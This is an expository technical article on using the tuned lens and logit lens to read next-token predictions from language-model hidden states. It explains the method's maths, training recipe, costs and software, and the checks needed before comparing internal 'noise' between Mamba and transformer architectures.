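# Using the tuned lens to compare noise in the intermediate representations of language-model architectures

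## Predictions inside a language model, and what noise in them means

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. It works in stages, and at each stage it holds a long list of numbers for every piece of text. The tuned lens is a set of small trained maps, one per stage, that turn those numbers into predictions, showing what the model would predict if it stopped there. In *Differential Mamba*, Schneider, Zimerman and Nachmani (2025) used it to compare two architectures and argued from the results that one has less internal noise. Whether that argument works depends on how these models produce a prediction and what "noise" means.

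### From tokens to a prediction

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. The vocabulary ranges from about 50,000 entries in some models to more than 250,000 in others. The model first converts each token into a vector, called its embedding, which a stack of layers then transforms. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) puts the usual depth of a transformer, the standard architecture, at 12 to 96 layers or more. The hidden state, h_ℓ, is the vector for one token position after layer ℓ. Its length is the same at every layer, at 512 numbers in the original transformer and far more in large models today.

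A layer does not replace the hidden state. It computes an update and adds it:

h_(ℓ+1) = h_ℓ + F_ℓ(h_ℓ)

F_ℓ stands for everything the next layer computes, including what it brings in from earlier positions, which the notation omits. Applying the equation repeatedly shows that the last hidden state is the embedding plus the sum of all the updates. This running sum is called the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as a communication channel in which every layer takes its input from the sum and adds its output back. What a layer adds, including material from an irrelevant sentence, stays there until a later layer actively removes it.

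Most current models normalise the hidden state before each layer uses it. Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of the vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation, which keeps the numbers in a steady range. After the last layer, the model normalises the hidden state once more and multiplies it by the unembedding, W_U, a matrix that produces one score (a logit) for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then exponentiates each logit and divides by the sum of the exponentials, which gives positive probabilities that sum to one. With a vocabulary of three tokens and logits of 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

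### Reading the prediction early

The logit lens applies the model's final normalisation and unembedding to an intermediate hidden state, which is possible because the hidden state has the same length at every layer. The tuned lens first applies a trained correction to the hidden state. Both produce a next-token distribution for that layer, called a latent prediction. In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) justify this practice by the idea of iterative inference, in which each layer slightly revises a provisional prediction.

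The case for this idea starts from the loss, the penalty that training reduces, which is high when the model gives the true next token a low probability. A small update to the hidden state lowers the loss if it points against the gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so training should push each layer towards such updates. Belrose and colleagues checked this on Pythia 6.9B, a transformer with 32 layers. In every layer, the cosine between update and gradient was negative at least 95% of the time. The cosines were small, never above 0.05 in size, but among random vectors of the same length only one pair in twenty had a cosine below −0.0006. When the team deleted layers one at a time, the model's error rose sharply for the first layer and barely for any other.

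This is good evidence for gradual refinement on average, over millions of tokens, but weaker evidence about one token at one layer. A vague early reading can be normal. Elhage and colleagues believe that the residual stream often sets aside dimensions for tokens other than the present one, and those dimensions are of little use for reading off the next token. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that on some tasks that require continuing a complex pattern, the latent predictions may also stay flat through the early and middle layers and settle only in the last few.

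The tuned lens is a kind of probe, a small model trained to predict some property from the hidden states of a larger model whose weights stay fixed. Barez and colleagues point out that a probe proves little by itself. If a probe succeeds, the information can be decoded from the hidden state, but later layers may not use it. If it fails, the information may be absent, or the probe may be too simple to extract it. A very flexible probe can also succeed by deriving the answer from incidental features.

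Two numbers describe how good a latent prediction is. KL divergence measures how far a distribution q is from a reference distribution p:

D(p‖q) = Σ p(v) log [p(v) / q(v)]

The sum runs over the vocabulary, and the result is in bits if the logarithm has base 2 and in nats if it is natural. Suppose only two tokens are possible, the final layer gives them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and an early layer gives them 0.5 each. Then D = 0.8 × log₂(1.6) + 0.2 × log₂(0.4), or about 0.28 bits. Swapping p and q gives about 0.32 bits, so the order matters. Belrose and colleagues compared the average probability that different readings give each vocabulary item. At most layers of the transformer GPT-Neo-2.7B, the logit lens's averages were 4 to 5 bits away from those of the model's own output. For comparison, the output averages of Pythia models with 160 million and 12 billion parameters were 0.0068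 bits apart.

Perplexity compares predictions with the text itself. It is the exponential of the average negative log probability that a model gives to each true next token. If a model gives three successive true tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, its perplexity is 4, which means that on average it is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity is better. *Mamba* (Gu and Dao, 2023), which introduced the architecture of that name, reports a perplexity of 10.56 on a large text collection called the Pile for a Mamba model with 130 million parameters, and 6.22 for one with 2.8 billion. In a weak model, an early layer may have a low KL divergence because its prediction closely matches the final one, but a high perplexity because both predict the text badly.

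### How earlier tokens get in

A transformer uses attention to bring in information from earlier tokens. For the current position i, it computes a weight α_ij for every position j up to and including i, then forms the weighted sum Σ α_ij v_j, where v_j is a vector computed from the hidden state at position j. It gets the weights by comparing position i with each position j and passing the resulting scores through a softmax. Gu and Dao stress that attention does not compress the context at all, so everything stays available, but the memory and computing time it needs grow with the length of the text. The softmax gives every token a weight above zero, and small weights add up. Suppose one relevant token scores 5 points above each of 1,000 irrelevant ones. Its weight is e⁵/(e⁵ + 1,000), or about 13%, and the irrelevant tokens together get the other 87%.

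Mamba keeps no such record. It carries the past in a recurrent state of fixed size, here called s to keep it apart from the hidden state, and updates it at each token. In the simplest case, which Gu and Dao derive,

s_t = (1 − g_t) s_(t−1) + g_t x_t

where x_t is the current input and the gate g_t, a number between 0 and 1, depends on that input. A gate near 0 skips the token, and a gate near 1 wipes out the past. The later version Mamba-2, as *From Markov to Laplace* (2025) describes it, likewise multiplies the old state by a decay factor that depends on the input. A fact therefore has to survive every update that follows it. If 100 filler tokens each had a gate of 0.05, about 0.6% of the fact's original weight would remain (0.95 to the power of 100), whereas with gates at 0 all of it would. Gu and Dao tested this kind of filtering with a task in which the model must copy certain tokens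 scattered at random among fillers. A layer with fixed parameters reached 18.3% accuracy. One whose parameters depend on the input reached 97.0%.

Despite that difference, Mamba also joins its blocks by normalisation and residual connections, so the update equation above still holds, with a recurrence inside F_ℓ where a transformer has attention. Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024), in *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, argued that a lens needs only this structure. They trained tuned lenses on three Mamba models and on RWKV, another recurrent architecture, and the perplexity of the latent predictions fell steadily with depth, as it does in transformers. A lens on Mamba reads the hidden state, not the recurrent state, so noise in the recurrent state affects the reading only if the block passes it into the hidden state.

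### What "noise" can mean

The term "noise" comes from *Differential Transformer* (Ye, Dong and colleagues, 2024), which uses "attention noise" for attention weight on irrelevant context that drowns out the right answer. Ye, Dong and colleagues hid an answer in a long text and measured how much attention the answer and the irrelevant context received. When the answer was at the end, an ordinary transformer gave it a score of 0.09 and the irrelevant context 0.49. Their design, which subtracts one set of attention weights from another to cancel what they share, gave the answer 0.40 and the irrelevant context 0.01.

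Schneider and colleagues extend the idea from weights to hidden states. According to them, models that give too much attention to irrelevant context end up with "noisy intermediate representations". They hypothesise that Mamba suffers more from this than transformers do, because it has no softmax to suppress small scores and because information from a distant token can reach the current one only through all the tokens in between. However, their experiments compare Mamba with a modified Mamba, not with a transformer. Gu and Dao's copying result gives some reason to doubt the hypothesis, at least where the irrelevant tokens are easy to recognise.

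Noise in the attention weights also doesn't always carry over to the hidden states. A token with a large weight adds little to the sum if its vector v_j is short, and a later layer can cancel what an earlier one added. Researchers also disagree about which attention weights count as noise. *Integral Transformer* (2025) interprets the noise in Ye and colleagues' work as mainly attention to special and less informative tokens. But Ye and colleagues also tested retrieval with distracting sentences that give the number for the wrong city. Attention to such a sentence is noise by their definition, even though the number in it is hardly uninformative.

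A toy model helps to keep the possible meanings apart. Write a hidden state as

h = s·u + c·v + ε

where u is the direction that encodes the fact the task needs and s (now just a number) is its strength, v is a direction that encodes irrelevant content with strength c, and ε is a disturbance that changes from one input to the next. A linear probe with weights w then gives the reading

w·h = s(w·u) + c(w·v) + w·ε

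Noise in the sense of irrelevant content corresponds to a large c. It need not affect the reading, since a probe perpendicular to v does not register it, but normalisation can still cause it to weaken the reading. For example, if u and v are perpendicular unit vectors, ε is zero, s = 3 and c = 4, the hidden state has length 5, and dividing by that length leaves the fact with strength 0.6. Without the irrelevant content, its strength after normalisation would be 1.

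Random variation around a signal is a wide spread in w·ε. Detecting it requires keeping the fact and the question fixed, changing the surrounding text, and measuring how far the reading moves, because an average over many different examples hides it. Theory gives some reason to treat disturbance and irrelevance separately. *How Can Mamba Learn In Context with Outliers and Generalize Provably?* (2025) analyses a simplified Mamba on prompts whose examples each contain a relevant and an irrelevant pattern, and in some cases an added outlier. The part of the model that acts like attention favours examples that share the query's relevant pattern, while the gating part favours examples that are close to the query and free of outliers. A change of architecture could improve one of these parts without changing the other.

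Poor readability means that w·u is small. The fact is in the hidden state, but the probe's weights point in a different direction. Elhage and colleagues observe that rotating the whole residual stream, together with every matrix that interacts with it, would not change the model's behavior. A probe fitted before the rotation would fail after it. Something similar happened when Belrose and colleagues ran one passage through GPT-Neo-2.7B. The logit lens gave no interpretable predictions before layer 21, but the tuned lens did, from the same hidden states. The logit lens's failure is therefore not good evidence that those states were noisy.

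Suppose a lens on layer 6 gives the right answer a probability of 0.02 in one model and 0.2 in another. Schneider and colleagues treat a low probability as a sign of high noise. The second model may carry less irrelevant content, or its hidden states may vary less from text to text. But its lens may also just fit better, or s may be larger because the model retrieves the fact a few layers sooner, while carrying just as much irrelevant content. We can't tell from the probabilities alone whether the second model is less noisy.

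## Training a tuned lens

A lens may fit one model better than another partly because of how the lens was trained. A tuned lens starts training as a logit lens, and each part it adds corrects a known fault in that lens.

### Where the logit lens goes wrong

Applying the update equation from layer ℓ upwards gives the model's output as a function of any intermediate hidden state:

logits = W_U norm[h_ℓ + F_ℓ(h_ℓ) + F_(ℓ+1)(h_(ℓ+1)) + …]

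Here "norm" is the final normalisation, and the dots stand for the updates of the remaining layers. The logit lens, which a pseudonymous blogger introduced in 2020, sets all the updates still to come to zero:

LogitLens(h_ℓ) = W_U norm[h_ℓ]

A softmax then turns the scores into probabilities. The readings move fairly steadily towards the final prediction on GPT-2, the blogger's first test case, but not on GPT-Neo. In 2021 the blogger tried to fix the method by keeping the model's last layer in the lens, which gives W_U norm[h_ℓ + F_L(h_ℓ)], but Belrose and colleagues found that this only partly helped. They had similar trouble with two other transformers, BLOOM and OPT 125M. In more than half of these models' layers, the logit lens often gave the highest probability to the latest input token, which is rarely a plausible next token.

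Paulo and colleagues saw the same thing in the earliest layers of Mamba and traced it to the models' use of a single matrix as both embedding and unembedding. An early hidden state is still close to the embedding of the current token. The unembedding scores each token by the dot product of its vector with the hidden state, so the current token gets a high score. As a result, Mamba's logit-lens perplexity was much higher than RWKV's in early layers, although the two were similar in later layers.

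Even where the readings look sensible, the logit lens favours some tokens over others. On GPT-Neo-2.7B, this preference produces the gap of 4 to 5 bits between the lens's average probabilities and the model's. Belrose and colleagues call this gap bias and explain why it matters with a bet. Suppose the lens gives the token "the" an average probability of 1% and the model, correctly, gives it 4%. Someone who pays the lens's price of 1 cent at every position for a bet that returns a dollar if the next token is "the" gains 3 cents per bet on average, without reading the text. A sound forecast would leave no such opportunity. We therefore can't interpret the change from one layer's reading to the next purely as a response to evidence, because part of it is a fixed preference fading.

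A low bias doesn't make a lens good, because a lens that ignored its input and always gave the model's average output would have a bias of zero.

Another fault comes from what Belrose and colleagues call representational drift, a gradual change in how the model encodes features from layer to layer. They computed the covariance matrix of the hidden states at each layer, which records how much each entry varies and how each pair of entries varies together. They compared layers by the cosine similarity of these matrices, treating each matrix as one long vector. In Pythia 12B, two entries with very large variance appear at layer 4 and dominate the comparison. Without those two entries, the similarity falls smoothly as layers get farther apart. The covariance also often changes sharply at the last layer, whose format is the one the unembedding takes as input.

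The outlying entries can distort the logit lens's output through layer normalisation alone. For example, if a hidden state has 1,024 entries, of which 1,023 have a typical size of 1 and one has the value 300, the standard deviation of the entries is about 9.4. Layer normalisation then shrinks the other entries by that factor. If a later layer removes the outlier before the final normalisation, this shrinkage doesn't affect the model's own output, but it still affects the logit lens, which skips that layer.

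### Adding a bias and a matrix

Setting the missing updates to zero is an arbitrary choice. If the later layers add roughly the same vector to every hidden state, the unembedding will have come to depend on it, and leaving it out gives the unembedding an input unlike any it saw in training. Belrose and colleagues therefore first replace the sum of the missing updates with a learned constant:

LogitLens(h_ℓ + b_ℓ)

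The vector b_ℓ has as many entries as the hidden state, and training chooses one such vector for each layer. It can supply what the later layers add on average, but it can't correct for drift, because a change in how the model encodes features affects different hidden states differently. For that they add a matrix A_ℓ, which maps the format of layer ℓ to the format of the last layer:

TunedLens(h_ℓ) = LogitLens(A_ℓ h_ℓ + b_ℓ)

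*Tuned Lens*, FAR and EleutherAI's documentation for the software, describes representations as being "rotated, shifted, or stretched" from layer to layer. The matrix can undo a rotation or a stretch, and the bias can undo a shift.

A toy model shows why the bias isn't enough. Its hidden states have two entries, and its vocabulary is Paris, London and Rome, whose rows in the unembedding are (2, 0), (0, 2) and (−2, 0). It has no normalisation, which keeps the arithmetic short. For one prompt, a question about the capital of France, the last hidden state is (1, 0). The logits are 2, 0 and −2, so the model gives Paris a probability of 0.867, London 0.117 and Rome 0.016.

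Now suppose that layer 6 already encodes the answer, but rotated 90 degrees anticlockwise, and that the later layers only rotate it back. The hidden state at layer 6 is (0, 1). The logit lens computes logits of 0, 2 and 0, which give London a probability of 0.79 and Paris 0.11. The KL divergence from the model's output to the lens's distribution is about 2.3 bits, even though the hidden state contains no noise.

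A bias of (1, −1) would repair this reading, since it moves (0, 1) to (1, 0). But a prompt about the capital of the United Kingdom ends at (0, 1) and passes through (−1, 0) at layer 6, which the logit lens reads as Rome. It needs a bias of (1, 1), and a lens has only one bias per layer. The matrix

A = [0 1; −1 0]

whose rows are (0, 1) and (−1, 0), turns every state back by 90 degrees. It maps (0, 1) to (1, 0) and (−1, 0) to (0, 1), so both readings match the model's output exactly.

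A translator can't recover information that a layer doesn't contain. If layer 6 held (0, 0) for both prompts because the model hadn't yet retrieved either city, multiplying by A would still give (0, 0), and both readings would depend only on b. The b with the lowest average KL divergence would then give the mean of the two final distributions, about 0.49 for Paris and 0.45 for London. This reading would contain no information about the prompt, even though it gives Rome a low probability.

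### Why the lens learns from the model

Training changes only the translators, so the model's final distribution stays fixed. At layer ℓ, training minimises the KL divergence D(p‖q_ℓ), averaged over all token positions in the training text, where p is the model's final distribution at a position and q_ℓ is the lens's distribution there. The loss is high where the model assigns a high probability to a token and the lens assigns it a low one.

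The slope of the loss with respect to the lens's logit for token v is q_ℓ(v) − p(v), the lens's error on that token. This explains how b_ℓ reduces bias. Leaving out the normalisation again, training has found the best b_ℓ when

Σ [q̄(v) − p̄(v)] u_v = 0

where the bars denote averages over the training text and u_v is the row of the unembedding for token v. Any systematic preference that a shift of the hidden state could reduce must have gone by then. In a model of width 1,024, the equation sets 1,024 conditions for 50,000 or more tokens, so the averages need not agree for every token. The corresponding condition for A_ℓ is that the errors, weighted in the same way, have no remaining correlation with any entry of the hidden state, much as in linear regression.

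Belrose and colleagues train the lens to match the model's distribution rather than to predict the true next token, so that training doesn't push the lens to learn more than the model has. Suppose a weak model is given "The capital of Australia is" and assigns a probability of 0.7 to Sydney and 0.2 to Canberra. A probe trained on the true text would lower its loss by putting Canberra first, and it may pick up that fact from its own training text. The tuned lens gets its lowest loss by giving Sydney 0.7, as the model does. The model's distribution also provides a target for every token in the vocabulary at each position, while the text provides only one correct token.

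Training a translator to match the model's final output does not reward it for predicting text better than the model, but it can still reward it for giving the model's answer too early. If a feature of the hidden state at layer 6 correlates with an answer that the model computes only at layer 20, the loss rewards the translator for using that feature to give the answer at layer 6. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) relays this objection from the developers of the J-lens, a lens built from causal effects. They argue that on prompts that need an unstated intermediate step, the tuned lens tends to skip ahead to the final answer. In a comparison of noise, a high needle probability at an early layer may therefore mean only that the answer can be predicted from that layer's hidden state, even though the model has not yet retrieved it.

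### The recipe

The procedure of Belrose and colleagues goes as follows.

1. Freeze the model, including its final normalisation and unembedding, so that only the translators can change.
2. Take text from the same source as the model's pretraining data but held out from training, and set part of it aside for evaluation.
3. Join the documents together and cut the result into chunks of 2,048 tokens.
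4. Set each A_ℓ to the identity matrix and each b_ℓ to zero, which makes every lens a logit lens at the start.
5. Run the model on 2^18 tokens (262,144, or 128 chunks) and compute the loss at every position and layer. If they don't fit in memory together, process a few chunks at a time and add up the gradients.
6. Scale the gradient down if its length exceeds 1, then update the translators by stochastic gradient descent with Nesterov momentum, a method that carries part of each step over into the next. Use a weight decay of 10^-3, which pulls the learned weights slightly towards zero.
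7. Repeat for 250 steps while the learning rate falls linearly from 1.0.
8. Evaluate the lens on 16.4 million tokens of the text set aside.

Training therefore uses 250 × 262,144 tokens, or about 65.5 million. *What do your logits know?* (2026) adopts the recipe with all its settings, using the validation split of a version of the Pile without copyrighted text for training and 16.4 million tokens of the test split for evaluation.

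The learning rate is easy to get wrong. Belrose and colleagues give a rate of 1.0. *LatentLens* (2026), a study of how language models represent images, follows their recipe as closely as possible but gives a rate of 0.1, with a momentum of 0.9. In the usual implementation of momentum, each step keeps 90% of the previous one, so under a steady gradient the steps grow to ten times their initial size. The two figures therefore agree if the 1.0 already includes this build-up. Anyone who enters 1.0 into an optimiser without checking may train with steps ten times too large.

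The effect of weight decay also depends on how the translator is written. *LatentLens* writes it as h + Wh + b, with W starting at zero, so the decay pulls W towards zero and the lens towards the logit lens. If the decay acted on A itself, it would pull the whole matrix towards zero. The pull is weak either way. With an effective learning rate that falls from 1.0 to zero over 250 steps, the decay alone would shrink a weight by about 12%.

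Belrose and colleagues left the model's last layer out of the lens for GPT-2, GPT-NeoX-20B, OPT and Pythia, kept it for GPT-Neo, and tried both for BLOOM. When they kept it, they lowered the learning rate to 0.25. Comparing two architectures requires the same choice for both, because a lens that includes a layer of the model can use that layer's computation to improve its readings.

The text used to train a lens also matters, because the lens learns averages and correlations from it. GPT-2 and BLOOM have no public validation sets, so Belrose and colleagues trained those models' lenses on the Pile's validation set, which may differ from the text the models were trained to predict. Paulo and colleagues avoided this problem because the Mamba, RWKV and transformer models they compared were all trained on the Pile, so each lens could be trained on the Pile's validation set.

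In *LatentLens*, the recipe brought almost no benefit. The paper trained its tuned lenses only on image tokens, about 1.15 million of them from 2,000 images. The tuned lens scored 1.8 percentage points above the logit lens in one of four pairs of a language model and an image encoder, and below it in the other three. An affine map may be the wrong tool for image tokens. But the training set had less than a fiftieth as many tokens as the original recipe uses, so the lenses may also have had too little training data.

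### Parameters, memory and time

A translator for hidden states of width d has d² parameters in its matrix and d in its bias. For a model with 48 layers and a width of 1,024, this comes to 1,049,600 parameters per layer and about 50.4 million in all.

An alternative is to train a new unembedding for each layer, as earlier work on image classifiers did. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, each matrix has 51.2 million parameters, more than all 48 translators together, and a full set has about 2.5 billion. With 250,000 tokens, a full set would have 12.3 billion. Belrose and colleagues found that training a new unembedding took considerably more steps and a larger batch, and often ended at a worse perplexity. Keeping the model's own unembedding also helps interpretation, because every layer's reading uses the same definition of each token.

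Because of the d² term, the lens needs many parameters for large models. *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale* (Pettyjohn, Sakarvadia et al., 2026) reports that one full translator per layer for LLaMA-3.1-405B would need 33.8 billion parameters. The paper replaces the full matrix with the identity plus the product of two thin matrices, d × r and r × d, which needs only 2dr + d parameters per layer. With r = 64, the lenses for the same model need 266 million parameters. For the 48-layer model above, r = 64 would reduce the total from 50.4 million to 6.3 million.

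This saving slightly reduces accuracy. On GPT-2 Small, a transformer with 12 layers, the KL divergence from the model's output to the lens's output averaged 0.543 across layers for full translators and 0.600 for translators with r = 64. The top tokens from the two kinds of lens matched least often at layer 0, at 56.7%. There is little reason to accept this loss when studying early layers in a small model.

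Pettyjohn and colleagues also found that very different translators can give nearly the same readings. Cutting a trained full translator down to rank 64 raised the KL divergence at the last layer by 54%, but a translator trained at rank 64 from the start came within 7% of the full one. A translator needs to be accurate only for hidden states that occur, and only to the extent that errors change the unembedding's output. For example, multiplying A_ℓ and b_ℓ by the same positive number leaves the reading unchanged, because the normalisation divides the number out. A difference between two models' translators is therefore poor evidence that the models differ, and a comparison should use the readings.

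A tuned lens's readings vary from one training run to the next. When Pettyjohn and colleagues trained the full lens for GPT-2 Small with three random seeds, the KL divergence at the last layer ranged from 0.039 to 0.049, so the highest value was about a quarter above the lowest. Someone who trains one lens per architecture can't tell whether a gap of that size between architectures comes from the models or from the seeds.

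Memory is often a tighter limit than the number of parameters. The loss needs a score for every vocabulary item at every position. For one chunk of 2,048 tokens and a vocabulary of 50,000, those scores take up about 0.4 gigabytes at 4 bytes each, and training 48 lenses at once takes nearly 20 gigabytes. Processing the layers one at a time lowers peak memory. Pettyjohn and colleagues instead compute the loss on a subset of the vocabulary. Using only the model's 512 most probable tokens lowered peak memory on GPT-2 Small from 16.3 to 4.8 gigabytes and raised the last layer's KL divergence only slightly, from 0.043 to 0.050. In the first four layers, however, the average KL divergence rose from 1.02 to 1.63. Because this method makes early layers look worse than they are, it is unsuitable for comparing layers by depth. Adding a random sample of the remaining tokens kept the early-layer average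 at 1.06 and used 8.2 gigabytes.

Training otherwise takes little compute. Belrose and colleagues could train a full set of translators in under an hour on one machine with eight A40 GPUs. In *pythia-160m-deduped*, one of their co-authors (username levmckinney, 2023) logged a run for the 160-million-parameter Pythia model that took 3 hours and 39 minutes on a single A10 GPU.

### What the 2023 experiments found

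Belrose and colleagues trained lenses on transformers with up to 20 billion parameters. For the Pythia models and GPT-NeoX-20B, the tuned lens had lower perplexity than the logit lens throughout, and its perplexity fell with depth. Its perplexity curves for separately trained models were also closer together than those of the logit lens. This closer agreement may matter more for comparing models, since it suggests that the logit lens itself causes part of the difference between two models' curves.

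On BLOOM 560M, the tuned lens had a substantially lower perplexity than the logit lens both with the last layer retained and without it, so the translator does more than the job of that layer. On GPT-Neo-2.7B, where the logit lens favoured certain tokens until the very end of the network, the tuned lens had a much lower bias.

These results are only weak evidence that the tuned lens reveals what the model is doing. A lens trained to match the model's output will nearly always predict text better than one that isn't trained, whether or not the model uses the features the lens relies on. Belrose and colleagues ran separate causal tests to check whether it does.

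Training also doesn't remove every peculiarity of an architecture. Paulo and colleagues show that tuned-lens readings from the earliest layers of a 130-million-parameter Mamba model still give the input token. This may be because the lens starts as the logit lens, which tends to assign a high probability to that token when embedding and unembedding share a matrix, and training doesn't change the lens enough. A comparison that includes Mamba should include a check of how much probability the early readings give to the current token. If the needle token is also the current token, its probability will be high for a reason unrelated to retrieval.

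### The state of the software

The research organisations FAR and EleutherAI publish tuned-lens, a Python package that implements the recipe. Its guide, *Training and evaluating lenses*, gives one command for training on the Pile's validation split and another for evaluating on 16.4 million tokens of the test split. Users can spread the work over several processors, split a model that is too large for one of them, and resume an interrupted run. They can also load the model's weights as 8-bit integers, which need roughly half the memory of 16-bit numbers, but this is a poor choice for measuring noise because rounding the weights disturbs the hidden states.

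The package has changed little since 2023. Its latest release, version 0.2.0, dates from 18 July 2023, according to piwheels' *tuned-lens* (2023) and Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software. The index's page on the code, Ecosyste.ms' *tuned-lens*, lists 15 open issues and a single push of new code in a year. FAR and EleutherAI still warn that the package hasn't reached version 1.0 and that its interface may change. The package sets minimum versions for PyTorch and most of its other dependencies but no maximum versions, so a new installation may include libraries several years newer than the code. To make a comparison repeatable, it is safer to record the exact versions or write the short training loop from scratch.

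Ready-trained lenses are available for a number of common transformers. The package's online collection, AlignmentResearch's *tuned-lens*, includes one for Llama-3-8B. New architectures usually have no ready-trained lens, and the package may be unable to locate the model's layers, final normalisation and unembedding. Paulo and colleagues used a lightly modified copy of the code for Mamba and RWKV. The simplest way to test such a modification is to apply the logit lens to the last hidden state, after the final layer. The result should equal the model's own output up to rounding error. If it doesn't, the code has probably applied the normalisation twice, left it out, or picked the wrong hidden state.

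## Checking that lenses on different architectures can be compared

Code that reproduces a model's output at the last layer can still yield a poor lens at earlier layers. A difference in how well two lenses fit can look like a difference in noise, so each lens needs its own checks before the models are compared.

### How well each lens fits

The check runs the lens on text that neither the model nor the lens was trained on. For every layer, it records the average KL divergence from the model's final distribution to the lens's distribution, and the lens's perplexity on the true next tokens.

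If the true next tokens occurred as often as the model predicts, the lens's average loss per token would exceed the model's by the KL divergence between their predictions. A much smaller gap in loss means the lens differs from the model mainly where the model is wrong about the text. Such a lens may have learned something from its own training text, which would make its readings worse evidence about the model.

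*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew et al., 2026) compares several lenses on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and tracks two more measures at each layer, top-1 accuracy and entropy. Top-1 accuracy is how often the lens and the model give the highest probability to the same token. Entropy is how widely a distribution spreads its probability over tokens. These measures help because lenses with the same KL divergence can fail in different ways. One may rank the model's top token first but give it too little probability, while another gives high probability to the wrong token.

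A KL divergence also needs a baseline. Suppose the reading is the same distribution at every position, whatever the text. The best such constant is p̄, the average of the model's final distributions, and its average KL divergence is

H(p̄) − mean of H(p)

where H(p) = −Σ p(v) log p(v) is the entropy of the final distribution at one position. In the toy model of the previous section, with its prompts about the capitals of France and the United Kingdom, this comes to 0.47 bits. The logit lens averages 2.2 bits on the same prompts. A lens could therefore remove more than three quarters of the divergence without using the prompt at all.

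The baseline differs between models, so comparing raw KL divergences can be misleading. If lenses on two models both have a divergence of 3 bits from the final output at some layer, but the baselines are 6 and 5 bits, the first lens has reduced the divergence by 50% and the second by 40%. Reporting this percentage next to the raw divergence makes the models easier to compare.

### Whether the lens uses its input

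A good fit at an early layer may come entirely from learned averages. Gurnee and colleagues found this when they compared the tuned lens with the logit lens. Before normalisation, the tuned lens gives token v the score

u_v · (A_ℓ h_ℓ + b_ℓ) = (A_ℓᵀ u_v) · h_ℓ + u_v · b_ℓ

where u_v is the token's row of the unembedding. The vector A_ℓᵀ u_v is the direction in the hidden state that raises the token's score. For the logit lens, that direction is u_v itself. In layers 0 to 33, roughly the first third of the network, the two directions for the same token had an average cosine similarity of about 0.9. Yet the lenses almost never agreed on the top token, and the KL divergence between their readings was high.

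The directions leave out the bias, so Gurnee and colleagues read the hidden state through the matrix alone, as LogitLens(A_ℓ h_ℓ). The divergence from the logit lens fell to nearly zero, so in these layers the matrix has almost the same effect on the readings as the identity. Any advantage the tuned lens has over the logit lens there must therefore come from the bias b_ℓ, which is the same for every prompt.

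Gurnee and colleagues conclude that the lens ignores its input at these depths. That conclusion also depends on the size of the bias. Suppose the matrix is the identity and two prompts give the hidden states (3, 0) and (0, 3), which are at right angles. Adding a bias of (1, 1) gives (4, 1) and (1, 4), whose cosine similarity is 0.47, so the readings can still differ a lot. Adding (10, 10) gives (13, 10) and (10, 13), whose similarity is 0.97. These two vectors are almost the same after normalisation, so the lens gives almost the same reading for both prompts.

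The bias-only readout tests this directly. It is the prediction that a tuned lens gives when a constant replaces its input:

BiasOnly_ℓ = LogitLens(A_ℓ h̄_ℓ + b_ℓ)

Here h̄_ℓ is the mean hidden state at layer ℓ over the lens's training text. This gives one distribution per layer, which is the same for every prompt.

Using zero as the constant would be simpler, since it leaves only LogitLens(b_ℓ), but it can give a misleading result. Belrose and colleagues explain why when they discuss erasing information from hidden states. If every hidden state has a large value along some direction, that value can act as part of a probe's bias, although it carries no information about the input. Setting it to zero then produces a vector unlike any the probe was trained on. They use the mean for this reason, and the same reasoning applies to the bias-only readout.

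The average KL divergence between the full lens reading and the bias-only readout measures how much the reading depends on the input, with a value near zero meaning hardly at all. Comparing their divergences from the model's final output shows how much that dependence improves the lens's match to the output. For a needle task, the bias-only probability of the needle token belongs in the same plot as the full lens's probability. If the full lens gives the token a probability of 0.012 at layer 4 and the bias-only readout gives it 0.011, nearly all of the reading comes from how common the token is.

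There are two possible explanations for a matrix that stays so close to the identity. The first is that the early hidden states may contain little that helps predict the next token. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) favours a similar explanation for a related finding, that very frequent tokens dominate the tuned lens's early top predictions. In one test, the lens gave these tokens about the same probability at each layer as the model did in its final output. In another, a custom lens received a thousand times fewer updates on the most frequent token, but that token still dominated the early predictions. The paper concludes that the pattern reflects the information in the early hidden states, not a bias of the lens.

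The tests are evidence against a simple training artefact, but they don't show that the readings change with the hidden state, because a constant reading can also match the model's average probabilities.

The matrix may also be able to do more, because an early hidden state contains at least the identity of the current token, as Gurnee and colleagues note about the first layer. That alone helps with prediction, since "the" often follows "of" and rarely follows "the". A matrix that used this information would differ from the identity matrix. The early result may therefore be partly due to training, which starts from the identity matrix and usually lasts only 250 steps. To test this, one could train the early translators several times longer and see whether the distance from the bias-only readout grows. A table of which tokens tend to follow which is a useful second baseline, because an early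 lens that can't match it is missing information that the hidden state contains.

The finding comes from one large transformer. A small Mamba model may have a longer or shorter stretch of layers in which the bias alone accounts for the lens's predictions, so each model in the comparison needs its own check.

### Moving a lens between layers and models

A translator that works at only one layer may have fitted peculiarities of that layer. Belrose and colleagues tested this by applying each lens to the hidden states of other layers. The transfer penalty from layer ℓ to layer ℓ′ is

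T(ℓ, ℓ′) = loss of lens ℓ on h_ℓ′ − loss of lens ℓ on h_ℓ

where the loss is the cross-entropy, the average negative log probability of the next token. The penalty is zero when the two layers are the same. In Pythia 12B it was low overall, and lowest between neighbouring layers. It also followed the similarity of the layers' covariance matrices closely, with a rank correlation of −0.78. The more alike two layers' hidden states were in how their entries varied, the less a lens lost in moving between them.

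The penalty was higher when a lens trained on layer 5 or later, where the model's two outlying entries are present, was run on a layer without them than when the transfer went the other way. A likely reason is that a lens trained with the outliers has adapted to their effect on the normalisation, so its readings go wrong when that effect is missing. Later layers also usually hold more information about the next token, which can lower the penalty and hide part of the mismatch when a lens trained on an earlier layer is run on a later one.

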